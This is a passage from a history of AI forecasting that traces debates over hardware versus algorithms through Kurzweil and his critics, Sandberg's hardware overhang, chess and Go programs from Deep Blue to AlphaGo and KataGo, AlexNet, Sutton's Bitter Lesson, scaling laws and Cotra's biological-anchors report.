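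Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different case against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*Technology Review*, 2011). They argued that running existing software faster would not be enough, and that the software needed would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They expected this understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress. They also argued that insights arrive irregularly and can't be predicted from a trend line.

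AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs Allen's argument as a rejection of three ways to get the software by 2045: understanding the brain, copying a brain, and building something equivalent from scratch. Copying a brain still requires understanding it, because a scan shows how the parts are arranged but not how each one behaves. AI Impacts found too little support in the article to judge whether any of the three would take until after 2045. Without a measure of how far brain science or AI has to go, a reader cannot tell whether slow progress would miss that date.

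Kurzweil answered in the same magazine, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of his reply. He compared the growth of computing to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the whole obeys precise laws. Particular technologies reach their limits, as vacuum tubes did, but researchers then have a strong incentive to find a replacement. This argument defends the hardware trend well but does little to answer Allen and Greaves, whose objection concerned the software.

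Kurzweil's argument from the genome, which resembles Moravec's, is more relevant. He estimated that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, far too little to specify every circuit separately, and concluded that the cortex repeats about a billion similar pattern recognizers. Experience adds much more information, but an AI system can learn from experience too. He proposed to find out what the brain's parts do and use those methods in machines, and denied that he wanted to simulate a brain without understanding it.

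The argument puts a limit on how complicated the design can be, but not on how hard it is to find. For example, a modern encryption key can be only 32 bytes long, yet nobody can find one by trying the possibilities. Kurzweil was relying on brain scans to narrow the search, and Allen and Greaves disagreed with him most directly on this point.

Kurzweil and his critics had both expected the software to depend largely on understanding the brain, and argued about how soon that understanding would come, but later progress mostly followed a different route. The language models of the 2020s took little from neuroscience beyond a loose idea of connected neurons. They came from the third route on AI Impacts' list, building something from scratch. Allen and Greaves had dismissed that route, arguing that AI research seemed far from success and was not speeding up.

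### Serial insight and the overhang

Shulman and Sandberg asked in 2010 what would follow if the critics were right that software was the bottleneck. Sandberg began his summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, with the view that extra staff can do little to speed up rare inventions and successive experiments. He called these steps serial bottlenecks because they have to happen one after another, and he expected them to make progress slow, intermittent and hard to predict.

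Sandberg assumed that once someone builds a human-level AI, its effective intelligence grows with the hardware it runs on. If the software turns out to be easy, the first system uses nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and its intelligence then grows about as fast as hardware improves.

If software is hard, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a budget that could run one copy of the system at the start of a ten-year delay could run about 100 copies when the system first works. After a twenty-year delay, it could run about 10,000. Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough would bring gradual change, while a late one would bring sudden change. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a breakthrough that was both late and smooth.

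He considered the late case dangerous. After decades of disappointment few people would be prepared, there would be little time to make the systems safe, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to skip precautions. One remedy he raised was to slow Moore's law deliberately, though he doubted that anyone would want to. Another was to work harder on brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in detail into a computer, because he expected its progress to be limited by hardware. But it might be limited by neuroscience instead, which would produce the same overhang. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds the risk that as the necessary hardware gets cheaper, more organizations can afford to build such a system, until perhaps anyone with a personal computer can.

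The two halves of the argument are hard to reconcile, because if hiring more human researchers speeds up discovery only a little, running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher should also speed it up only a little. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model that divides work into routine and novel parts. Many agents can share the routine parts, but adding agents does not produce new insights any sooner. Faster thinking is different from more copies, because a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person could do a year of serial thinking in under four days.

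Salamon (2011) made the case for an overhang in terms of speed, arguing that if software is the bottleneck, the first human-level systems may run much faster than people. This avoids the difficulty if extra hardware can make a single mind faster. Since about 2005, however, most of the growth in computing has come from using more processors at once. Bostrom had already noted in 2000 that the planned Blue Gene would get its power from parallelism, not dramatically faster processors. Engineers can speed up a neural network by spreading it over many chips, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging data. An overhang of 10,000 would therefore increase thinking speed by much less than 10,000 times.

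Copies might still help by removing some of the serial steps. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, where engineers have to find, build and test each improvement before starting the next. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many improvements at once. The copies would first have to build better research tools like this, and the acceleration would come later.

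The hardware needed for training undermines the other half of the inference, that an early success leaves no computing power to spare. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100 chips, which can together perform about 1.6 × 10^19 16-bit operations a second. If each copy needs 4 × 10^13 operations a second, those chips could on paper run about 400,000 copies as soon as the training ended. A developer with just enough hardware to train a system therefore has enough to run many copies of it, however early it arrives. Sandberg's contrast between early and late success holds only when running the system takes more hardware than training it.

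He also gave little weight to the possibility that software would keep improving after the first success. If AI systems find more efficient methods, they can become more capable on existing hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from preliminary evidence that software advances alone might compress years of AI progress into months or less. If so, sudden change could also follow an early breakthrough.

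Chess is a small test of whether an overhang makes progress abrupt. Hippke estimates that a personal computer from 1994 was fast enough to run a program as strong as Kasparov, so for years programmers had faster machines than they needed but lacked the method. The better methods came as a long series of small improvements, and the largest jump in the Swedish ratings equaled about four years of ordinary progress. An overhang produces a sudden change only if one missing idea accounts for most of the gap.

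AI in general has so far developed in a similar way. Language models arrived long after the first brain-scale supercomputer, so they were late by Moravec's measure. They improved over several years, and most new versions used more computing power than the ones before. This late arrival and gradual improvement is close to the combination Sandberg thought hard to defend. An abrupt change could still come if AI systems take over most of the research.

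## 1997 to 2019: Go and the limits of brute force

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Go programs were still weak in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said that year that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after studying the game for a few months, according to a 2016 article in the Deccan Herald.

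### Why the chess method failed

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) puts the number of legal moves in a typical Go position at about 250, compared with about 35 in chess. Without pruning, a program that looks six plies ahead has to score about 240 trillion positions, some 130,000 times as many as in chess.

Each position is also harder to score. Counting the pieces is a useful start in chess, but in Go every stone is alike. A group of stones holds territory only if the opponent cannot capture it, and a player may have to read many moves ahead to find out. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, considered this the bigger problem. By their figures, the small 9-by-9 board allows about 10^38 positions, fewer than the 10^45 of chess, yet no program beat a world-class player in an even game of Go on any size of board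 until Fuego did in 2009. Fuego did not score positions the way chess programs do.

### Hut's forecast and Hsu's

In 1997 Hut thought it might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer", for a computer to beat people at Go. The journalist who interviewed him wrote that a decent program would need to recognize subtle patterns and draw on intuitive knowledge, which nobody then knew how to make a program do.

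Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, disagreed. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he predicted that engineers could use Deep Blue's brute-force method to build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years. The leading Go programmers belittled that method, but he remembered that chess experts had once belittled it too.

1. Pruning can shrink the search tree. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of moves a program has to consider at each turn to about its square root. Null-move pruning asks whether a side would still stand well if it passed its turn, and drops the line if so. Together they leave roughly the fourth root, or about four moves out of 200. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could then look 12 plies ahead in Go.
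2. Scoring each final position properly might take a further search of 1,000 to 1 million positions, to settle which stones will survive.
3. A single chip made with 2007 technology could be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue. Combining 480 of them would give another factor of 100, and ten years of Moore's law another 100. The result would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue, enough for even the most expensive scoring in his range.

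The second part was weaker because a typical game has more than ten groups of stones in doubt at once. Hsu calculated that interactions between them could raise the computation required from 1 million to something like 1 million to the tenth power. He hoped to avoid this by storing the results of local fights and reusing them when nothing nearby had changed, but he called the resulting amount of computation only "conceivable".

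His date depended heavily on that guess. His figures imply that engineers could have built the machine in 2007 if scoring took 1,000 positions, but not until about 2032 if it took a billion, since he expected speed to grow a hundredfold per decade.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006, a year before Hsu's article, researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, a method that mostly avoids the scoring problem because a finished Go game is easy to score. To judge a position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this many times. If black wins 73% of the random games after one move and 54% after another, the first move is probably better for black.

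The program does not spread its random games evenly. It builds a tree of possible moves by repeating four steps:

1. Follow the tree from the current position to one of its end points, preferring moves that have done well but sometimes trying neglected ones.
2. Play a random game from there to the finish.
3. Add the result to the record of every position along the path.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

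When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins. A move that won 65,000 of 100,000 games is a safer choice than one that won seven of ten.

This gave Go programmers a reliable way to turn faster machines into stronger play, as chess programmers had long had. In theory the method approaches perfect play as the number of random games grows, so better hardware alone could be enough, but nobody could say how much hardware that would take. Programs improved quickly at first and more slowly later. By 2014, as Schaeffer and colleagues report, a program called Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional on the full board, but only with a four-stone handicap. They rated the best programs as strong amateurs and expected them to match the best professionals eventually if programmers added a little knowledge of the game.

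### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two deep neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, which lets the search concentrate on a few good candidates. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team trained them in stages:

1. They trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move that a strong human player had made. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier work.
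2. They had a copy of this network play against its own earlier versions, and adjusted it towards the moves that won. The new version beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
3. They took 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved network had played against itself, and trained the value network to predict the winners. Training on whole human games had failed, because positions from the same game are so similar that the network memorized the results.

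To evaluate a position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quickly played-out game. The value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the improved policy network, but needed 15,000 times less computation. Without any search, the improved policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program that simulated 100,000 games for every move.

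In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, using 1,202 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 176 GPUs (graphics chips, which suit neural networks). In March 2016 a version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1. That version ran on 48 TPUs, chips Google had designed for neural networks.

### Stronger play on less hardware

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe using a single network, which started with random settings, to do the work of both earlier ones. The program played against itself and ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so the team trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The next search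 then used the improved network. The program no longer played out games at random, because the network's own estimates were good enough.

After three days and 4.9 million games, this program beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs while its opponent used 48. The team then trained a larger network for 40 days. The ratings in the table come from a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move. They include a rating for AlphaGo Master, which had Zero's design but began its training with human games.

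| Version | Learned from | Hardware while playing | Elo rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
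| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | Beat Master 89–11 |

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit AlphaGo's falling power use first to hardware and then to algorithms. The change from GPUs to TPUs cut the chips' rated power from over 40,000 watts to about 10,000. The later drop from 48 TPUs to 4 came with a gain of more than 1,100 Elo points, which better chips could hardly explain. The team measured part of the algorithmic gain by training four network designs on the same games. A newer design from image recognition added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

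Playing took less hardware, but training still took a great deal. AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess, used 5,000 TPUs for several days to learn Go, or about 41 TPU-years. Facebook's copy of the method, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) then introduced KataGo, which surpassed ELF's final network after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. That was about a fiftieth of the GPU time ELF had used, on the same model of GPU.

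Some of the saving came from getting more information out of each game. In AlphaZero's procedure, the network learns to judge positions from only one result per game, a win or a loss. Wu had the program search thoroughly on only some of its moves, initially a quarter, and quickly on the rest, so it finished more games with the same computation. He also trained the network to predict who would own each point on the board at the end. A wrong prediction shows which part of the board the network misjudged.

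Wu measured six of the techniques by removing them one at a time in two-day training runs. Each had sped up learning by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65, and the factors multiply to about nine, or about 3.6 without the two techniques that depend on features of Go. Wu suspected that the techniques help more in longer runs, and that engineering differences explain some of the remaining gap between nine and fifty. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which takes KataGo as its closest practical precedent, cautions that chess may require dividing the computation differently.

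KataGo's developers later used far more computation to make it stronger. By the time of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its latest networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about thirty times as many as the original run.

### Right about the date, wrong about the method

AlphaGo beat Lee within the ten years Hsu had predicted, and Hut admitted in 2016 that he had been "way off". But Hsu had planned to search up to a million times as many positions as Deep Blue. In its match with Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, and spent much more computation on each one. The journalist of 1997 was closer than Hsu about the method, since AlphaGo's networks recognize patterns.

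Hsu may have been closer on how much computing power was needed than on how to use it. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough. Thompson and colleagues estimate from a rough count of processors that AlphaGo had at least 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power when it beat Lee. They note that the true figure may be much larger, so the agreement could be luck.

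The case gives some support to forecasting from hardware. Faster machines make many methods practical at about the same time, including ones the forecaster has not thought of, so a date can be right even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Hut, by contrast, relied on the poor play of the programs of 1997, which was no guide to what a new method might do. But AlphaGo's success also depended on someone finding a good way to judge Go positions by 2016, and Hsu's hardware calculation gave no reason to expect that. If nobody had, his date would have depended on whether his stored local results worked, which remained untested after AlphaGo succeeded.

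### The hardware trend in Go and chess

Thompson and colleagues ran the same kind of regression for Go as for chess, using 104 observations since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more rating points, almost the same as the 242 they found for chess. But computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88% in chess.

As with chess, the percentage measures how closely the programs follow the fitted line, not hardware's share of the progress. Go ratings were typically about 400 points off the line, compared with about 180 for chess, so Go programs with similar computing power differed much more in strength than chess programs did. This is consistent with Go programmers changing their basic method twice in ten years.

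Taken at face value, however, the slope of the line implies that hardware accounts for about nine-tenths of the trend, as it did for chess. Computing power for Go doubled about every year, which at 246 points per tenfold increase comes to 74 points a year. Go programs gained 84 points a year on average, though that figure goes back to the 1970s. But like the line for chess, this one has no separate term for better software.

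AlphaGo provides a cleaner measurement of the effect of hardware, because the team ran the same program on different amounts of it. The version on many machines had about 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs as the single-machine version, and won 77% of their games. That is a difference of about 210 Elo points, or roughly 150 per tenfold increase in hardware. This may fall short of 246 partly because coordinating many machines is difficult.

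### Exchanging the methods and the machines

This history partly supports both the hardware and the algorithm explanations. AlphaGo needed chips far faster than those of 1997, but faster chips had not taken Monte Carlo programs beyond strong amateur play. The obvious test is to run the 2006 Monte Carlo method on 2016 machines and AlphaGo's method on 1997 machines.

The AlphaGo team ran something close to the first experiment. They played the single-machine version of AlphaGo against the strongest commercial and open-source programs of 2015, which all used refined forms of Monte Carlo tree search, and against one older program. With five seconds a move on each side, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. It still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave that program four free stones.

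This does not test Crazy Stone on AlphaGo's largest hardware, but a generous calculation suggests it would still have fallen short. Crazy Stone's rating was about 1,900 on DeepMind's scale. If it had earned that rating on one processor, moving to 1,202 would have been a little over three tenfold increases. At 246 points per tenfold increase, it would have reached about 2,660, well below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. The 246-point figure comes from a different rating scale, so the result is only approximate, though the figure probably overstates the effect of hardware by including some gains from software.

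Only arithmetic indicates whether the 2016 method could have run on 1997 machines. A computer of the time could have run a trained network, slowly. Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, almost as high as that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used 176 GPUs. If the Zero network's 40 layers of processing were the size of those Wu describes, it needed about 3.4 × 10^10 operations to choose a move. At one operation per instruction, a 500-MIPS computer of 1998 would have taken a little over a minute per move, given enough memory.

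Training the network would have been much harder. KataGo's training took 1.4 GPU-years on chips with a theoretical maximum of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, and the fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed about 117 years to do the same work. If the chips ran at a third of their maximum, it would still have needed about 40 years, and both estimates assume techniques from 2019. Training with as much computation as ELF used would have taken fifty times longer. AlphaGo's training began with human games and may have needed considerably less computation, so the conclusion is less certain for a program that only had to beat Fan Hui. But its designers would also have needed many trial runs, and Go researchers in 1997 did not have the world's fastest supercomputer to themselves.

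## 2012 to 2020: old learning methods on new hardware

AlphaGo used convolutional neural networks, a design that dates from the 1980s and that most computer vision researchers ignored until 2012. That year a convolutional network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its success is weaker evidence for the hardware claim than it seems. AlexNet ran main methods that were over twenty years old on new chips, but its training photographs and some of the techniques that made it trainable were also new.

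Programs in the contest learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, then had to name the object in a new one, choosing from 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They averaged the predictions of seven networks to get that figure, but one network alone had an error rate of 18.2% and would still have won.

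### What AlexNet needed

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error on an example, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect an edge or an eye wherever one appears and has far fewer weights to learn than an ordinary layer. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, three ordinary ones and 60 million weights.

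In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) trained many variants of a near-copy of AlexNet on smaller versions of the photographs, usually changing one thing at a time. Their standard network's first guess was right 47.1% of the time. The table uses their results for the photographs and for rectified linear units.

| Ingredient | When it became available | Effect of removing or reducing it |
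|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | By the 1970s; popular from the mid-1980s | No working substitute in 2012 |
| Convolutional layers | 1982; trained by backpropagation from 1989 | Removing one middle layer costs about 2 percentage points |
| Graphics chips (GPUs) | Used for neural networks from about 2004; AlexNet's model dates from 2010 | Training takes about a year and a half on a good desktop computer of 2005 |
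| ImageNet photographs | 2009 | With a sixth of them, accuracy falls from 47.1% to 30.5% |
| Rectified linear units | 2010 | With an older function, tanh, accuracy falls from 47.1% to 40.1% |
| Dropout | 2012 | The network largely memorizes its training photographs |

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations. The network uses 1.4 × 10^9 operations to label a photograph and about three times as many to learn from one, and it went through the 1.2 million training photographs 90 times. Two graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each, did the training in five to six days. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks at Bell Laboratories, recalled in *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) that a typical research workstation in the 1990s performed 10 million operations a second. At that speed, the training would have taken about 1,500 years.

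In 1997, 15 years before AlexNet, the fastest supercomputer could have trained it in four days at full speed, or in about twelve if it ran at a third of full speed, as the graphics cards did. But vision researchers did not have such a machine to experiment with. Graphics chips mainly made the computation cheap. In 2012 Google researchers published a network that recognized cats, using 16,000 processor cores. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

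However, nobody had the necessary photographs in 1997. When Fei-Fei Li's group released ImageNet in 2009, most collections of labelled images still held only tens of thousands. ImageNet grew to 15 million. Li recalled in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient.

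The experiments support them but also show that computing power mattered. Training Mishkin's network on a sixth of the photographs lowered its accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. Making the network a quarter as wide, which cuts the computation to roughly a tenth, lowered it by 21.5 points. On the 2010 version of the contest, AlexNet's first guess was right only 8.2 points more often than the best earlier method's. Either cut could therefore have erased AlexNet's lead, although having fewer photographs would also have hurt the older methods.

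### How old were the methods?

A rectified linear unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Older functions such as tanh flatten out for large inputs, which slows learning. In a small test by Krizhevsky and colleagues, a network with rectified linear units learned six times as fast as one with tanh. At that ratio, training AlexNet with tanh would have taken more than a month instead of less than a week. If chip speed doubles every 18 months, hardware would take about four years to provide the same speedup.

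Dropout switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. It roughly doubled the number of steps needed, but without it AlexNet did much worse on new photographs than on those it had learned from. Two other techniques mattered less, adding 1.4 and 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, so AlexNet would probably have won without them.

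Mishkin's tests come close to the experiment that AI Impacts proposed, which was to run 1980s ideas on modern machines. With tanh, which neural networks already used in 1986, the network reached 85% of the standard network's accuracy. With the sigmoid, another standard function of the time, it did not learn. Adding batch normalization, a technique from 2015, raised the sigmoid network's accuracy to 47.5%, slightly above the standard network's. The tanh network still used dropout and a modern way of setting its initial weights. An exact copy of a 1980s method might therefore have failed even with the chips and photographs of 2012, but researchers had more than one way to fix it.

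In his history, LeCun attributes the loss of interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s to slow computers, a shortage of large labelled datasets and a lack of shared software. He credits the revival around 2013 to better methods, larger datasets, cheap graphics chips and open-source software. Several groups had run convolutional networks on graphics chips before Krizhevsky did. His program was efficient enough for a very large network, and because his team released the code, almost everyone in the field was using such networks within two years.

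### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, thought that cases like AlexNet followed a general pattern. The argument of *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) goes roughly as follows:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so researchers who wait slightly longer than a typical project lasts will have massively more of it.
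2. Building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computation.
3. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
4. Time that researchers spend on one approach is time they do not spend on the other.
5. In the long run, general methods based on search and learning will therefore win, and researchers should work on those.

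Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Go fits his argument best, since AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat earlier versions that were first trained on them. Chess is a less clear example. Michael Nielsen, who described himself as an interested outsider, pointed out in his notes on the essay that much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost, and he called the system a hybrid of search and knowledge. In speech recognition, Sutton says that statistical methods that did more computation won the 1970s contest, but Harpy, which met the contest's target, was less statistical than its predecessor Dragon and searched less. Statistical methods took over the field later.

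The second premise allows for some benefit from human knowledge, and KataGo provides a rough estimate of how much. Techniques that depended on features of Go account for a factor of about 2.5 in its ninefold gain in training speed. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, that 2.5-fold gain equals about two years of hardware progress.

Nielsen's main objection was that Sutton says general methods "ultimately" win without saying when. He guessed that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, which seems likely given how long training would have taken on the machines of the time. A hybrid method can be the better choice for decades, so the missing timescale is a serious gap for a forecaster.

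The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the successful systems still depended on human ingenuity, which had only moved elsewhere. People had designed convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in a picture, because learning this from examples would take far more computation. People also chose each network's structure, planned its training and labelled its data. TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022) takes this to mean that the field had replaced one kind of human ingenuity with a more successful kind.

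Brooks also thought some built-in knowledge was still missing. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. He wrote that a person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red and people can recognize a colour under different lighting.

Sutton had already granted part of this, writing that modern vision networks used only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. He and Brooks disagreed more about how much those design choices matter than about the facts. Convolution uses general knowledge about pictures, whereas the older vision programs contained much more specific ideas about what to look for. Brooks is right that both approaches used human knowledge, but AlexNet still shows that researchers gained a great deal by building in less of it.

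Brooks's doubts about hardware have held up less well. He wrote that Moore's law was slowing, and that some chip designers reported that computation per chip would soon take twenty years to double. Yet the leading AI chips became about 3,000 times as fast between 2016 and 2026, partly by using numbers with fewer bits and partly through specialization. Brooks had expected specialization, but feared it would tie the hardware to particular kinds of network.

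Sutton's essay is about which algorithms researchers should look for, though it can sound like a defence of the hardware claim. Search and learning are themselves algorithms, and someone had to invent backpropagation, alpha-beta pruning and Monte Carlo tree search before faster machines could make use of them. Sutton wrote that massive computation produced results when "a means was found to put it to good use". His argument conflicts with McCarthy's 1973 advice to work out first what a program must know about the world, but not with McCarthy's belief that the field needed better methods.

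Some later evidence for the essay is ambiguous in the same way. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study in which general techniques for stabilizing a network's training did better than techniques designed for reinforcement learning. This supports Sutton's preference for general methods, but these techniques were still algorithmic improvements.

### The scaling laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much a given amount of extra computation improves networks that predict text, which Sutton had not estimated. Their score, called loss, is lower when the network gives a higher probability to the word or word piece that actually comes next. A loss of 3 means this probability is typically about 5%.

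The loss followed a power law in the size of the network, the amount of training text and the computation used for training. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. If *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant, the law for compute has the form

*L* = (*C*₀ ÷ *C*)^α,

where α is about 0.05. It assumes that the network is a suitable size and has enough text. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. A network with a loss of 3 would improve to 2.67, which raises the typical probability of the right answer from 5% to 7%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

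These returns were small, but they were predictable and had not levelled off. Mishkin's image network had gained very little when it was made more than three times as wide, and Monte Carlo Go programs had improved more slowly after their first few years. But the method that Kaplan and colleagues tested kept improving over a very wide range, and changing the network's depth or width made little difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers could also estimate the benefit of a larger training run before paying for it.

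The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues reported changed the dispute about hardware and algorithms. Researchers could now ask how much compute and text an existing method would need to reach a given loss, as well as whether they had the right method. But the law predicts loss, and researchers cannot tell from it alone what loss would amount to human-level ability. A better algorithm may also reach the same loss with less compute. The network design that Kaplan and colleagues studied was only three years old.

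Later work corrected the law in two ways. The simple formula lets the loss fall towards zero, but even an ideal model cannot always predict the next word, because a text can continue in many ways. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a formula from 2022 that allows for this:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^a + *B* ÷ *D*^b.

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the network, *D* is the number of pieces of training text, and *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. *E* is the loss of an ideal model, which no amount of compute can remove. The other two terms shrink as the network and its training text grow. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended training very large networks on relatively little text, but the 2022 work found that the text should grow about as fast as the network.

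### Which ideas researchers discover

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker of Google argued that the available hardware affects which algorithms researchers pursue, whereas all these comparisons treat the two as separate inputs. Her main example is what she calls the lost decades between the first work on the main components of neural networks and the networks' wide acceptance. An ordinary processor carries out instructions one after another and has to move data through a narrow connection to memory. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, work that a graphics chip can divide among many small processors. Manufacturers had developed graphics chips for games and films, so their usefulness to AI was an accident.

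Software also hindered neural networks. Until the mid-1990s AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited rules and logic but made neural networks awkward to write. Most of the computers built for AI in the 1980s were also better suited to logic programs.

According to LeCun, neural networks from the 1950s to the 1980s mostly used units that were either on or off, largely because computers multiplied so slowly. Backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly, and these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions a second. He considers this one reason the method did not catch on until the late 1980s. People had already worked out the mathematics by the 1970s, so slow hardware delayed the method's use more than its invention.

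A shortage of hardware can therefore look like a shortage of algorithms. Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that many researchers in the 1980s wrongly concluded that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult. Those researchers would have said the field needed a new method, when it mainly needed more computation and labelled data. The reverse also happens. Without rectified linear units, training AlexNet would have required much faster chips.

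Hooker's account does not explain the whole delay. In the early 1990s, LeCun's colleagues built a chip called ANNA that ran convolutional networks about 500 times as fast as the best workstations. It was almost used commercially to read envelopes and bank cheques, but its users chose software on more ordinary chips. LeCun concluded that the performance of the whole system matters much more than a chip's raw speed. Faster chips also could not have supplied the labelled photographs that researchers lacked until 2009.

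Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her modern example is capsule networks, designed to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of an object's parts better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the graphics chips and other accelerators that AI researchers use, so testing them at a large scale is expensive. Hooker estimated that developing a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Few companies would spend that on capsule networks without first seeing them succeed at a large scale.

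## 2020 to 2026: forecasts move from brain speed to training cost

The scaling laws of 2020 let forecasters estimate the cost of training a much larger network before anyone built one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used this kind of law to replace the vaguest part of the older forecasts, the software lag, which was the time allowed for people to write the program. She assumed that machine learning would produce the program, then estimated how many operations the training would take and when someone could afford them.

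She wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander, who summarized the report in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* in 2022, thought such a system would probably have to be about as smart as a person. Her dates are therefore roughly comparable with forecasts of human-level AI.

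### From one brain to a training run

Cotra started from the brain estimate that her colleague Joseph Carlsmith was preparing. His main method multiplies the 10^13 to 10^15 signals that cross the brain's synapses each second by the 1 to 100 FLOP he allows for reproducing the effect of each one, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with 10^15 in the middle.

Carlsmith based his probable upper limit of 10^21 FLOP/s on the brain's energy supply. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, and one FLOP normally involves erasing many bits.

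Cotra took 10^15 as her central figure and raised it to 10^16, partly because engineered devices often perform worse than their natural counterparts. Judging by the networks of the time, one that did 10^16 operations for each second of its experience would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She then calculated the training compute as

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

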